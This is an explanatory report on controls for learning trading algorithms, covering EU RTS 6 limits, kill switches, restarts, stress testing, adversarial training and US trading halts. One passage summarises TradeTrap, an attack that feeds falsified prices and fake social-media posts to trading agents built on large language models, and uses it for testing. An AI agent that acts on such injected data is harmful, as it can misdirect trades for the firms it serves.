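RTS 6 requires firms to set price collars, maximum order values and volumes, a limit on the number of messages, and limits on market and credit risk. It also requires a throttle that counts how often a strategy has run. After a set number of repetitions, the system shuts off until a designated employee turns it back on. The throttle is aimed at runaway programs like Knight Capital's.

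Each of these limits can backfire. A collar of 95 to 105 blocks every sale at 90, so after a real fall the program can't sell shares that are losing money. A loss limit that forces an immediate sale can make the program sell at the bottom of a false fall. The message limit covers cancellations as well as new orders, so a market maker that reaches it might be unable to cancel outdated quotes.

RTS 6 allows a firm to send a blocked order in exceptional circumstances if the risk-management function verifies it and a designated person authorises it. This process makes sense for a single large order, but it is too slow for a market maker that changes its quotes many times a second.

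ESMA, the EU markets authority, added non-binding guidance on these limits in a briefing on 26 February 2026 (ESMA, 2026). It distinguishes hard blocks, which traders can't override, from soft blocks, which warn them. ESMA recommends that traders have to take an active step to dismiss a warning, such as retyping the order's details. At Citigroup in 2022, a trader dismissed a list of 711 warnings without reading it all. ESMA also expects firms to check the whole order as well as the smaller pieces that an algorithm cuts it into.

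One of ESMA's recommendations could weaken a limit when prices are false. In its briefing, ESMA calls it good practice, where feasible, to measure the market impact of a firm's orders during the day and update the limits as conditions change. If software widens a price collar when volatility rises, false prices can loosen the collar just as they loosen the program's own alarm. A firm could let software tighten a limit but require a person to loosen it. On a day of real volatility, the program would then trade less than it safely could until someone loosened the limit.

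### The kill switch

A kill switch cancels a firm's outstanding orders, whatever the cause of the problem. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to cancel any or all of these orders immediately. According to ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an official answer to a question about the rule, a single decision by the firm must be enough to withdraw all its orders or any subset of them, but the firm doesn't need one button connected to every system.

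The switch doesn't close positions or correct what the program has learned. A program that is short 836 shares stays short. If its learning process keeps running, it will continue to learn from false prices while it isn't trading, so a firm should freeze the learning when it uses the switch.

If a firm presses the switch because of a false alarm, it can no longer adjust its positions, and the loss of its orders can make prices fall further when others sell. Suppose the order book can absorb 2,000 shares for each dollar the price falls, and one firm supplies half of the buy orders. If that firm leaves, a sale of 1,000 shares lowers the price by $1.00 instead of $0.50. On 6 May 2010, many firms paused at once for sensible reasons, and some shares traded for a cent.

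RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to shut down its algorithm without creating disorderly trading. ESMA's 2017 answer likewise calls for gradual procedures. For example, a market maker could first reduce its quotes from 1,000 shares to 100. That cuts its loss on each bad quote by nine-tenths and leaves some orders in the book. It works less well if all market makers do it together, because the market then loses nine-tenths of the shares they were quoting.

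### Starting again

A program that restarts with a corrupted baseline can do more damage than it did before the firm stopped it. Restarting without any history may be even worse. If the program restarts while the share is at 90 and takes the first price as its baseline, it sells 1,000 shares short when the price returns to 100. A program that had kept learning throughout would have ended up 836 shares short.

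Before resuming trading, staff can compare the learned baseline with an independent price and restore an old copy if necessary. They can then begin with small orders. They should settle these rules in advance, since they will have little time during a crash. RTS 6 requires plans that ensure a timely resumption where appropriate, but doesn't specify how to check what a program has learned.

Waiting costs the firm its usual earnings, and it can also prolong the crisis. If each market maker waits for the order book to fill up before returning, the book stays empty. The price in a related market is a better signal for when to restart, because it doesn't depend on competitors returning first.

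### Testing with the learning switched on

A firm can test its algorithm by replaying a past crash, but the algorithm must be able to learn during the replay. If the firm freezes the model, it can't learn the crash prices as normal, which is the failure the test is meant to detect. The data should also arrive in their original order and at their original speed, because a program that measures time in seconds responds differently when the replay runs faster.

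The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, covered ten firms that trade with their own money. Some tested their algorithms on historical periods of stress, others on invented scenarios, and others on both. The better ones quickly added new market shocks to their test data. Some firms' simulations lacked sophistication or didn't seem to cover a wide range of scenarios. The published findings don't mention algorithms that learn while they trade.

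Past crashes include few clean examples of false data, so a firm also has to create its own test cases. It can take an ordinary day's data and insert a single absurd print, three minutes of prices at 90, or a slow drift that stays within every gate. It can also corrupt one feed and leave the others intact to see whether the data check responds.

The most useful results are how far the baseline moves and how long it takes to recover. The firm should also record the program's largest position and loss. It should repeat the test with a fall that never reverses, because otherwise a program that never updates its baseline would get a perfect score.

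RTS 6 already requires an annual stress test to check whether a firm's systems can handle twice the highest number of messages from the past six months. If a program counts time in prints, doubling the number of prints per second makes it learn twice as fast. The half-life of its baseline falls from about 3.5 seconds at 20 prints a second to about 1.7 seconds at 40. A firm could record the baseline during the required test with little extra work.

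A firm can also run a new version on live data without sending orders. This reveals problems with current feeds that old data might not contain, but it doesn't show how other traders would respond to the algorithm's orders. The FCA found that firms then made small pilot trades in the real market and examined them closely.

### Why a replay can look too safe

In a replay, the next price is already recorded, so the program can sell any quantity without lowering it. The trend-following program described earlier sold 200 shares after bad news, and its selling turned a $1 fall into a $2 fall. In a replay, it would sell only 100 shares, and the price would stay at $99. The replay would therefore leave out half of the fall and everything the program would have learned from that half.

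*Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (Yang and Xu, 2026) tested the same trained market makers in two simulated markets that differed only in whether trades moved the price. In the market with price impact, each unit traded moved the price by 1.00 against the market maker, from a starting price of 100. Average profits there were 28% to 32% lower for the three training methods with complete figures. This was the strongest price impact tested, and the study measured profit, not errors in a learned baseline.

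Pilot trades are too small to move the price much, so they don't show how the market would respond to the algorithm's full-size trades. A firm can add an assumed price impact to its replay of past market data, or build a simulated market in which other programs respond to the algorithm. Both methods are only as accurate as the firm's assumptions about how the market responds, and that response is hardest to predict in a crash.

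### Training against an adversary

A firm can also try to make its trading program more robust by training it against an adversary in a simulated market, as Wang and colleagues did. *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Spooner and Savani, 2020) introduced this approach, called adversarial training, to market making. The adversary earned a reward when the market maker lost money. It could change the price trend, the rate at which orders arrived, and how quickly the chance of a trade fell as the market maker quoted further from the price.

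The study compared the programs by their Sharpe ratio, here the average profit divided by its standard deviation. A market maker with ordinary training earned 67.0 on average with a standard deviation of 12.0, a ratio of 5.57. One trained against the full adversary earned slightly less, 65.1, but with a standard deviation of 6.7, which raised the ratio to 9.78. Its quotes were almost as competitive, with an average spread of 1.44, compared with 1.42 for the market maker with ordinary training.

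The benefit depended on what the adversary controlled. The ratio was 5.11 when the adversary could change only the arrival of orders and 5.27 when it could change only the effect of distance, neither better than with ordinary training. Training a program for one kind of stress may therefore not prepare it for another.

Yang and Xu tested the 2020 method in 19 harder simulated markets, which included bursts of orders and trades that moved the price. They compared it with training in randomly varied markets, using average profit in the worst tenth of runs, and it did better in only 9 of the 19. Their own version, which gave the adversary more control and the market maker a better memory for the sequence of events, beat the 2020 method in all 19 and random training in 18. In one especially difficult market, random training lost an average of 1.4 in the worst tenth of runs, while the 2020 method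 earned 4.5 and the new one 10.7.

Two papers from 2025 varied the stress in other ways. *ARL-Based Multi-Action Market Making with Hawkes Processes and Variable Volatility* trained market makers at volatility settings of 2 and 200. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, a market maker that had never faced an adversary coped to some degree with adversarial markets after training alongside a market maker that had.

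None of these experiments tested false prices. The adversary changed only how the simulated market behaved. In the 2020 and 2026 studies, the program received only its inventory and the time as inputs, not the price, and the simulator placed the program's quotes around the true price. The results are good evidence that adversarial training can prepare a program for difficult markets, but they provide little evidence about whether it would resist a broken price feed.

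*TradeTrap* (2025) comes closer, describing an attack that intercepts market-data requests from trading agents based on large language models and returns falsified prices with matching fake social-media posts. The attack can test whether an agent acts on false data, but these agents don't update a baseline after each reported trade. A simulator that trains an online learner against false prices would need to keep the true price separate from the price the learner receives, and let the adversary alter only the received price.

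### What the rules require

RTS 6 treats an algorithm as something that a firm finishes, tests and then releases. Before releasing it or making a substantial update, the firm must test it in an environment separate from live trading, and a person designated by senior management must authorise it. The tests must ensure that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways and keeps working in stressed markets. The firm must also set limits in advance on the price, size and number of its orders, on its positions, and on how many instruments it trades and on how many exchanges. It must review its systems and write a validation report every year.

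ESMA's briefing applies this framework to AI without creating new duties. ESMA expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. It also expects them to consider the risks of trading signals from methods such as reinforcement learning when they design order limits.

The FCA found that all ten firms had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. Testing and record-keeping were less consistent, and some firms had outdated policies or unclear procedures for releasing algorithms. The regulator required two firms to give formal assurances that they would improve, according to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom-of-information request.

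American rules focus on the orders rather than the algorithm. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced the market access rule, which applies to brokers that have direct access to an exchange or give customers such access. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires these brokers to reject orders that exceed "pre-set credit or capital thresholds" or appropriate limits on price and size. Each broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control" and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

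The American rule doesn't require a broker to test how an algorithm learns, but its emphasis on pre-set thresholds is still useful. A threshold isn't really pre-set if a learning program recalculates it from live prices.

### When does a learning model become a different model?

The European duty to retest an algorithm after every material change is poorly suited to an online learner, whose behaviour changes with every print. At 20 prints a second, it changes 468,000 times in a six-and-a-half-hour day, so nobody can test and approve each change. RTS 6 also requires a firm to record who made each material change and who approved it, but nobody makes or approves an automatic update.

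A firm could argue that the algorithm is the updating rule, which stays the same, and that the baseline is just data. That is reasonable for a running average that stays close to the market. Taken literally, though, it would mean that learning could never be a material change, even if the program ended up trading in a way nobody had tested.

A better safeguard would account for ESMA's warning that small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change. ESMA's briefing gives this warning in both its general guidance on testing and its discussion of AI. In the example, no single false print moves the baseline by more than 0.10, so an alarm set at 0.20 per update would never go off, even though the baseline moves by a total of 8.36 in three minutes.

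The firm should therefore measure the total change in its model since the last tested version. Comparing the model only with yesterday's version can miss gradual change, since 0.5% a day adds up to more than 10% in 20 trading days. The firm can regularly give the live model and the tested one the same set of market situations and compare their orders. This also works for a neural network, where a change in the weights is hard to interpret directly.

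The firm can then test the algorithm across a range of learned states and treat any state outside that range as a material change. Suppose it has tested baselines within 2.00 of an independent price and standard deviations of up to 0.50. The first false print raises the standard deviation to 1.00, which is outside the range. Even if the firm checked only the baseline, it would detect the problem at the 23rd print.

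A real market shock can also push the model out of the tested range, and nobody can review a model within seconds. The firm needs a fallback it has already tested and approved, such as a simpler program with fixed settings and small orders. The fallback would keep some of the firm's quotes in the market while people decide whether the new prices are real.

The briefing doesn't say whether a firm may define material change this way. It says firms should consider testing again after changes such as "retraining or modifying machine learning components", but not whether an automatic update after a print counts as retraining. The FCA found that some firms already check for material changes they had misclassified as minor. For an online learner, that check would have to run continuously.

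## Do exchange trading halts break the cycle?

A trading halt stops trading, but it doesn't correct what a program has learned. American exchanges halt trading in a stock when its price moves too far from its average over the previous five minutes. That average moves with the price, so a steady fall can lower it without triggering a halt. A halt does give people a few minutes to check the price and the program.

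### How the American halts work

Market-wide circuit breakers stop trading in all American shares when the S&P 500 falls too far below the previous day's close. According to a guide by the broker Pepperstone, a 7% move stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% move stops it for another 15, and a 20% move closes the market for the day. The guide also lists rises as triggers, but only falls count. The breakers stopped trading four times in the first half of 2020.

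For single shares, the exchanges introduced the limit up-limit down rule in April 2013, in response to the crash of 6 May 2010. *Twenty-Third Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (Jarkowski, 2023) sets out the full text. A central data processor calculates a reference price for each share by averaging the prices of all eligible trades over the previous five minutes. It sets a price band on either side of the reference price, and exchanges must block trades outside the bands. For shares above $3, the bands are 5% from the reference price for members of the S&P 500 and Russell 1000 indices and 10% for most others. The 5% bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day.

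A share enters a limit state if the lowest offer to sell drops to the lower band or the highest bid rises to the upper band. Traders can still trade at the band, and if they use up or cancel all the orders there within 15 seconds, normal trading resumes. Otherwise the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause on every exchange. It then tries to reopen trading with an auction that matches the waiting orders at a single price.

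The limit up-limit down (LULD) rule doesn't automatically stop trading when buyers disappear. Suppose the reference price is 100, the lower band is 95, the best offer is 99 and the best bid is 80. The band blocks a sale at 80, but the offer is still above 95, so the stock doesn't enter the limit state that can lead to an automatic pause. The exchange may pause trading but doesn't have to. The *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) of the LULD Operating Committee, which runs the rule, counts more than a million of these "straddle states" in 2025. The committee treats them mainly as a sign of wide quotes, not of a fault in the rule.

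### The exchange has a moving baseline too

The five-minute average resembles the baseline of the trading programs it is supposed to restrain. At one trade a second, the prices in a weighted mean with a learning rate of 0.01 are on average 99 seconds old, compared with about 150 seconds in the five-minute average. The main difference is that the processor changes the reference price only when the average has moved by at least 1%, and then keeps the new price for at least 30 seconds.

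Suppose a share with 5% bands starts at 100 and falls by 1.5% a minute. The table compares its moving lower band with a limit fixed at 10% below the previous close of 100.

| Minutes | Price | Five-minute average | 5% below the average | Fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 90.0 |
| 5 | 92.7 | 96.3 | 91.5 | 90.0 |
| 7 | 90.0 | 93.4 | 88.8 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 86.0 | 89.3 | 84.8 | 90.0 |
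| 20 | 73.9 | 76.8 | 72.9 | 90.0 |

After twenty minutes, the share has lost 26% without reaching its lower band. Because of the 1% rule, the actual band can be slightly higher than the table shows, but it is still just below the price. The fixed limit would have stopped the fall after seven minutes.

The moving band therefore limits how fast a price can fall but not how far. The limit is about 1.6% a minute for a share with 5% bands and over 3% a minute for one with 10% bands. A share that matched the S&P 500's rise at a steady pace over ten minutes during the false tariff report of April 2025 would have gained about 0.8% a minute, half the limit for 5% bands.

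A faster fall does trigger a halt, but the reopening price then becomes the new reference price. If trading in the share pauses at 95 and reopens at 95, the new bands are 90.25 and 99.75. If the same thing happens twice more, the price falls to 85.74 in less than 16 minutes. The upper band can also hinder a recovery. If 100 was the correct price all along, nobody can buy at that price immediately after the first reopening.

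The reference price can also update too slowly. If a share doesn't trade for five minutes, its old reference price stays in force. Jarkowski describes a hypothetical fund whose holdings rise in value all morning while nobody trades the fund itself. Eventually the lowest offer is above the upper band, so a willing buyer can't buy. A pause would help here because the auction would produce a current price and reset the bands.

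### A limit tied to a fixed price

False trades can't lower a fixed price limit, but real news can make it out of date. American exchanges have chosen fixed limits for the overnight trading they were due to start late on Sunday 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026).

The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) describes the overnight rule, which applies from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. New York time. The rule uses two reference prices, the official close and the last sale as of 7:45 p.m., so that the limits can reflect news released after the close. The lower limit is 20% below the lower of the two, and the upper limit is 20% above the higher. If a share closes at 100 and trades at 110 at 7:45 p.m., it can trade between 80 and 132 all night. Reaching a limit doesn't trigger an automatic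 pause. The listing exchange can declare a halt, but the share then stays halted for the rest of the overnight session.

Clancy (2026) reports in *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned* that participants at a roundtable in September objected that the limits could leave shares trading at unrealistic values. Suppose both reference prices are 100, and at 10 p.m. a bidder offers 150 a share for the company. The share can't trade above 120 until 4 a.m. If some holders sell at 120, a learning program will take that price as normal, although the limit produced it and the share is probably worth much more.

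The SEC calls the overnight rule a first step, and the exchanges plan to revise it using data from the new sessions. Combining the two kinds of limit would cover more cases, because a moving band catches sudden jumps and a fixed limit further out catches a long slide. The market-wide breakers already set a fixed limit for the index, but a single share can collapse during regular hours without moving the index much.

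### 24 August 2015

The rule's hardest early test came on 24 August 2015, when American shares opened sharply lower amid fears about China's economy. Nearly 1,300 trading halts occurred that day, mostly in exchange-traded products, which are mainly funds whose shares trade on an exchange.

The figure of 1,278 halts is probably the total for all securities, although The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* attributes them all to 327 such products. Markets Media reported that an SEC commissioner quoted an estimate that these products accounted for about 85% of the day's halts. Financial Advisor likewise reports more than 1,000 halts in the 327 products, or about three each.

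The SEC's staff examined August 24, 2015, in an 88-page research note. *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015) describes the note's conclusions as purely factual, with no policy recommendations. The note identified the large number of market orders as one factor. Financial Advisor explains that these orders added to an excess of selling and pushed prices down further. Some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held.

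One false price can lead to several halts because the reference price resets after each one. Suppose a fund is worth 100 but reopens at 80 because few buyers have returned. With 5% bands, it can't trade above 84. If buyers push it to the upper band each time and it reopens there, it would go through four more halts, at 84.00, 88.20, 92.61 and 97.24, before it could trade at 100. Those halts would delay the correction by at least 21 minutes, even though traders already knew the price was wrong.

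Halts in individual shares also make it harder to value a fund. A market maker can add up the prices of the fund's holdings, but for a halted share it has only the last price before the halt. If that price is too high, the fund appears to trade at a discount. A program that learns the normal difference between the price of a fund and the value of its holdings could then learn the wrong difference, even if every trade in the fund was at a sensible price.

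The exchanges later changed the rule. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* had proposed extending halts until the exchange cleared the imbalance between buy and sell orders. Under the current rule, a pause ends only when the listing exchange reports a reopening price, and no exchange may resume trading without new bands. The listing exchange publishes a collar for the auction price and can extend the auction. If a technical fault prevents it from reopening the share, the processor uses the band that caused the pause as the new reference price and triples the width of the bands for the first 30 seconds. A change approved in 2019 also removed the double-width bands that applied just after the market opened.

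These changes make it less likely that a few orders will set the next reference price, but successive halts can still lower the bands because the reopening price becomes the new reference.

### 3 June 2024

The Consolidated Tape Association (CTA), which distributes prices for shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange, had a fault in its price bands from 9:30 to 10:27 a.m. on 3 June 2024. The fault halted trading in up to 40 shares and other securities, according to a statement in Fox Business' *NYSE technical trading glitch hits Berkshire Hathaway, others*. The CTA said a new software release may have been responsible, The Stack reports. It switched to a second data centre that was still running the old version.

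The same morning, Berkshire Hathaway's class A shares appeared to trade at $185.10, a drop of 99.97%. The exchange halted them at 9:50. Trading resumed at 11:35 at $648,000, up 3.3% on the day, according to *Berkshire Hathaway resumes trade after NYSE glitch showed shares down 99.97%*.

It is unclear whether the faulty bands also caused the false prices. BNN Bloomberg (2024) treats the mistaken halts and the odd trades as separate problems. Markets Media quotes Joe Saluzzi, a trader, who objects that wrong bands alone wouldn't explain the trades. A sale at $185 should first have used up all the higher bids in the order book. A missing or wrong band can allow a trade at an absurd price, but something else has to remove those bids first.

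The exchange announced at 9 p.m. that it would cancel all trades at or below $603,718.30 (Fortune, 2024). That threshold was about 4% below the previous close, so even a correct 5% band could have allowed some of the cancelled prices. As on 6 May 2010, an online learner would have updated on the trades before they were cancelled, this time more than eleven hours before. With a learning rate of 0.01, ten trades at $185 would have lowered a baseline of $627,000 to about $567,000. A program that updated only on new trades would have kept the lower baseline throughout the halt, which lasted an hour and three-quarters.

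The fault also shows why it is risky to use the official bands as an independent check on a program's baseline. The bands usually come from outside the firm, but they are calculated from the same trades as the baseline, and both can fail at the same time.

### Do halts calm prices?

Shares that reach a band usually leave it without a halt. The Operating Committee counted 97,195 limit states in 2025 and 10,763 pauses, so about 89% ended without a pause. This suggests that 15 seconds is often enough for trading to return to normal. But buyers may not have come back, since a limit state also ends if sellers cancel their orders. The counts also don't show what would have happened without the bands.

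Jarkowski presents a more informative test, which the exchanges ran on thinly traded funds between late 2019 and mid-2021. These funds had 10% price bands, and the researchers looked at the 101,956 trades that 5% bands would have blocked. Five minutes later, the mid-price had moved back from the trade price in 70.5% of cases, but had returned inside the 5% band in only 54.5%. After ten minutes, the figures were 75.7% and 65.2%.

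A move beyond 5% was often temporary, but in nearly half of cases the market was still beyond the limit five minutes later. Like a gate with a time-out, a halt blocks some real changes in value along with the false ones. The study's result comes mainly from unusual days, since just ten days accounted for 59% of the trades. The exchanges used the study to propose narrower bands for these funds, but the SEC rejected the proposal in September 2024.

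Halts can also be followed by more volatility. In a 1994 study of halts on the New York Stock Exchange, Lee, Ready and Seguin found that volatility was 50% to 115% higher on the first full trading day after a halt than after similar periods without one. The study is weak evidence about automatic pauses, because those halts were mostly a response to news or an imbalance of orders and often lasted much longer than five minutes.

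A limit may also attract the price towards it, because traders who fear being unable to sell during a halt have a reason to sell before it begins. Economists call this the magnet effect. In January 2016, China introduced market-wide circuit breakers that halted trading for 15 minutes after a main share index moved 5% and closed the market for the day after it moved 7%. On 7 January, the index's fall reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming after the first halt. The authorities suspended the breakers after four days of use. The rush to sell is consistent with the magnet effect, but prices were already falling for other reasons.

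The exchanges' fund study found no sign of a magnet effect. Funds that moved from 10% bands to 5% bands had fewer limit states than funds that kept the wider bands, but they should have had more if narrow bands attracted prices. However, few funds changed groups, and some did so because trading in them had increased, which could itself have steadied their prices.

There is even less evidence that halts push trading elsewhere. A pause under the American rule covers every American stock exchange, so traders can't move to another one. But the rule doesn't cover options, and traders can also use futures, related funds or foreign markets. If they sell there instead, prices may fall, and programs that infer the halted share's value from those prices will lower their estimates during the pause.

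The best-known apparent success is the five-second halt in E-mini futures trading on 6 May 2010, after which futures prices soon recovered. This is only one case, and individual shares kept falling after the halt. The evidence supports short halts as a way to interrupt selling when the cause is a temporary lack of buyers. There is much weaker evidence that they make prices more accurate.

### What a halt does to a learning program

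A halt helps even a program with no safeguards of its own, because it limits how far a false price can move. With 5% bands, the share in the running example couldn't fall from 100 to below 95 until the first pause ended. The bands don't help if the fault is in the firm's own data feed, because the real market is still trading normally.

The pause may still come too late to protect the baseline. Suppose trades continue at 95 throughout the 15-second limit state, and a program has a learning rate of 0.01. At one trade a second, its baseline falls from 100 to 99.30 before the pause begins. At twenty trades a second, it falls to 95.25, almost all the way to the new price.

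If the program updates its estimate of the normal price only when a trade occurs, the estimate stays the same during the pause. When the share reopens at 100, the price is 4.75 above the faster-learning program's estimate. The strategy that bets on a return to normal held about 25 shares when trading stopped. It immediately sells 500, which leaves it 475 short. Those sales could push the price back down in an auction or in the thin market just after it.

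A program that measures time in seconds can give more weight to a print that follows a long gap. With a half-life of 69 seconds, the first print after a five-minute pause moves its baseline 95% of the way to the new price, so its recovery depends almost entirely on whether the reopening auction sets an accurate price. If the share reopens at 100, the error practically disappears. If it reopens at a false price of 90, the baseline drops from 99.30 to 90.46 in one step.

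The reopening can also distort the program's estimate of volatility. Suppose a program calculates volatility from successive price changes, and its estimate of the standard deviation is 0.11 when trading stops at 95. A reopening at 100 raises the estimate to 0.51, because the program treats a price change that reflects five minutes of news as an ordinary change between consecutive trades. A program that sizes its position in inverse proportion to volatility would then sell more than three-quarters of its shares, although the price has just recovered. Excluding the reopening jump from the estimate, or adjusting the jump for the time elapsed, would avoid this.

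The pause also gives staff time to restore an earlier state of the algorithm and check it against an outside price. Five minutes is much longer than the fraction of a second in which a fast program stops flagging abnormal prices, but it is short for deciding whether news is true. In the case of the tariff rumour, 25 minutes passed between the start of the rally and the White House denial. The exchange reopens trading in the share when its auction succeeds, whether or not any firm has checked its algorithm.

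### A kill switch for the whole market?

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden said that the Bank of England's simulations could explore whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches for AI trading. The law firm Burges Salmon quotes her as saying these would "limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She also raised the possibility of building public policy objectives into AI agents' goals.

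Seers (2026) describes the switches as under consideration, and The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) notes that Breeden proposed no specific rules. Members of parliament had accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The Bank rejected that description in an April letter, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

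The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, went further on 30 September by calling for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). A switch that turns off AI systems isn't necessarily one that stops trading, and the two would need different powers and technology.

The Bank has not said what would trigger a market-wide switch, who would control it or which trades it would stop. A price trigger would work much like the existing breakers and would require the same choice between a fixed and a moving reference price. A trigger for faulty AI would require someone to establish within seconds or minutes that a model was at fault, which investigators have had trouble doing even months after a crash.

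Machine learning is so common at high-frequency firms that stopping only the AI programs could remove most of the market makers too, leaving people to trade in an almost empty order book.
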